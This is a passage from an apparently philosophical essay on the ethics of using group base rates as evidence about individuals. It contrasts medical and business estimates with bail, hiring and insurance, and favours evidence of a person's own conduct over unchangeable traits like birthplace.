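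There is also little objection to group rates when nobody is being blamed and the person concerned benefits from an accurate estimate. A doctor can start from how common a disease is at a patient's age, and an advisor can tell the restaurant owner how many restaurants close. Enoch and colleagues think it is perfectly rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record.

The positions differ on bail, hiring and insurance, where using a group rate can harm one person and ignoring it can harm another. But even in these cases, Thomson's causal test and the incentive argument both support using evidence of what the person has done. A defendant's missed court dates may help explain why he would miss another, and he could have attended them. His birthplace may predict a missed date just as well, but he can't change it.
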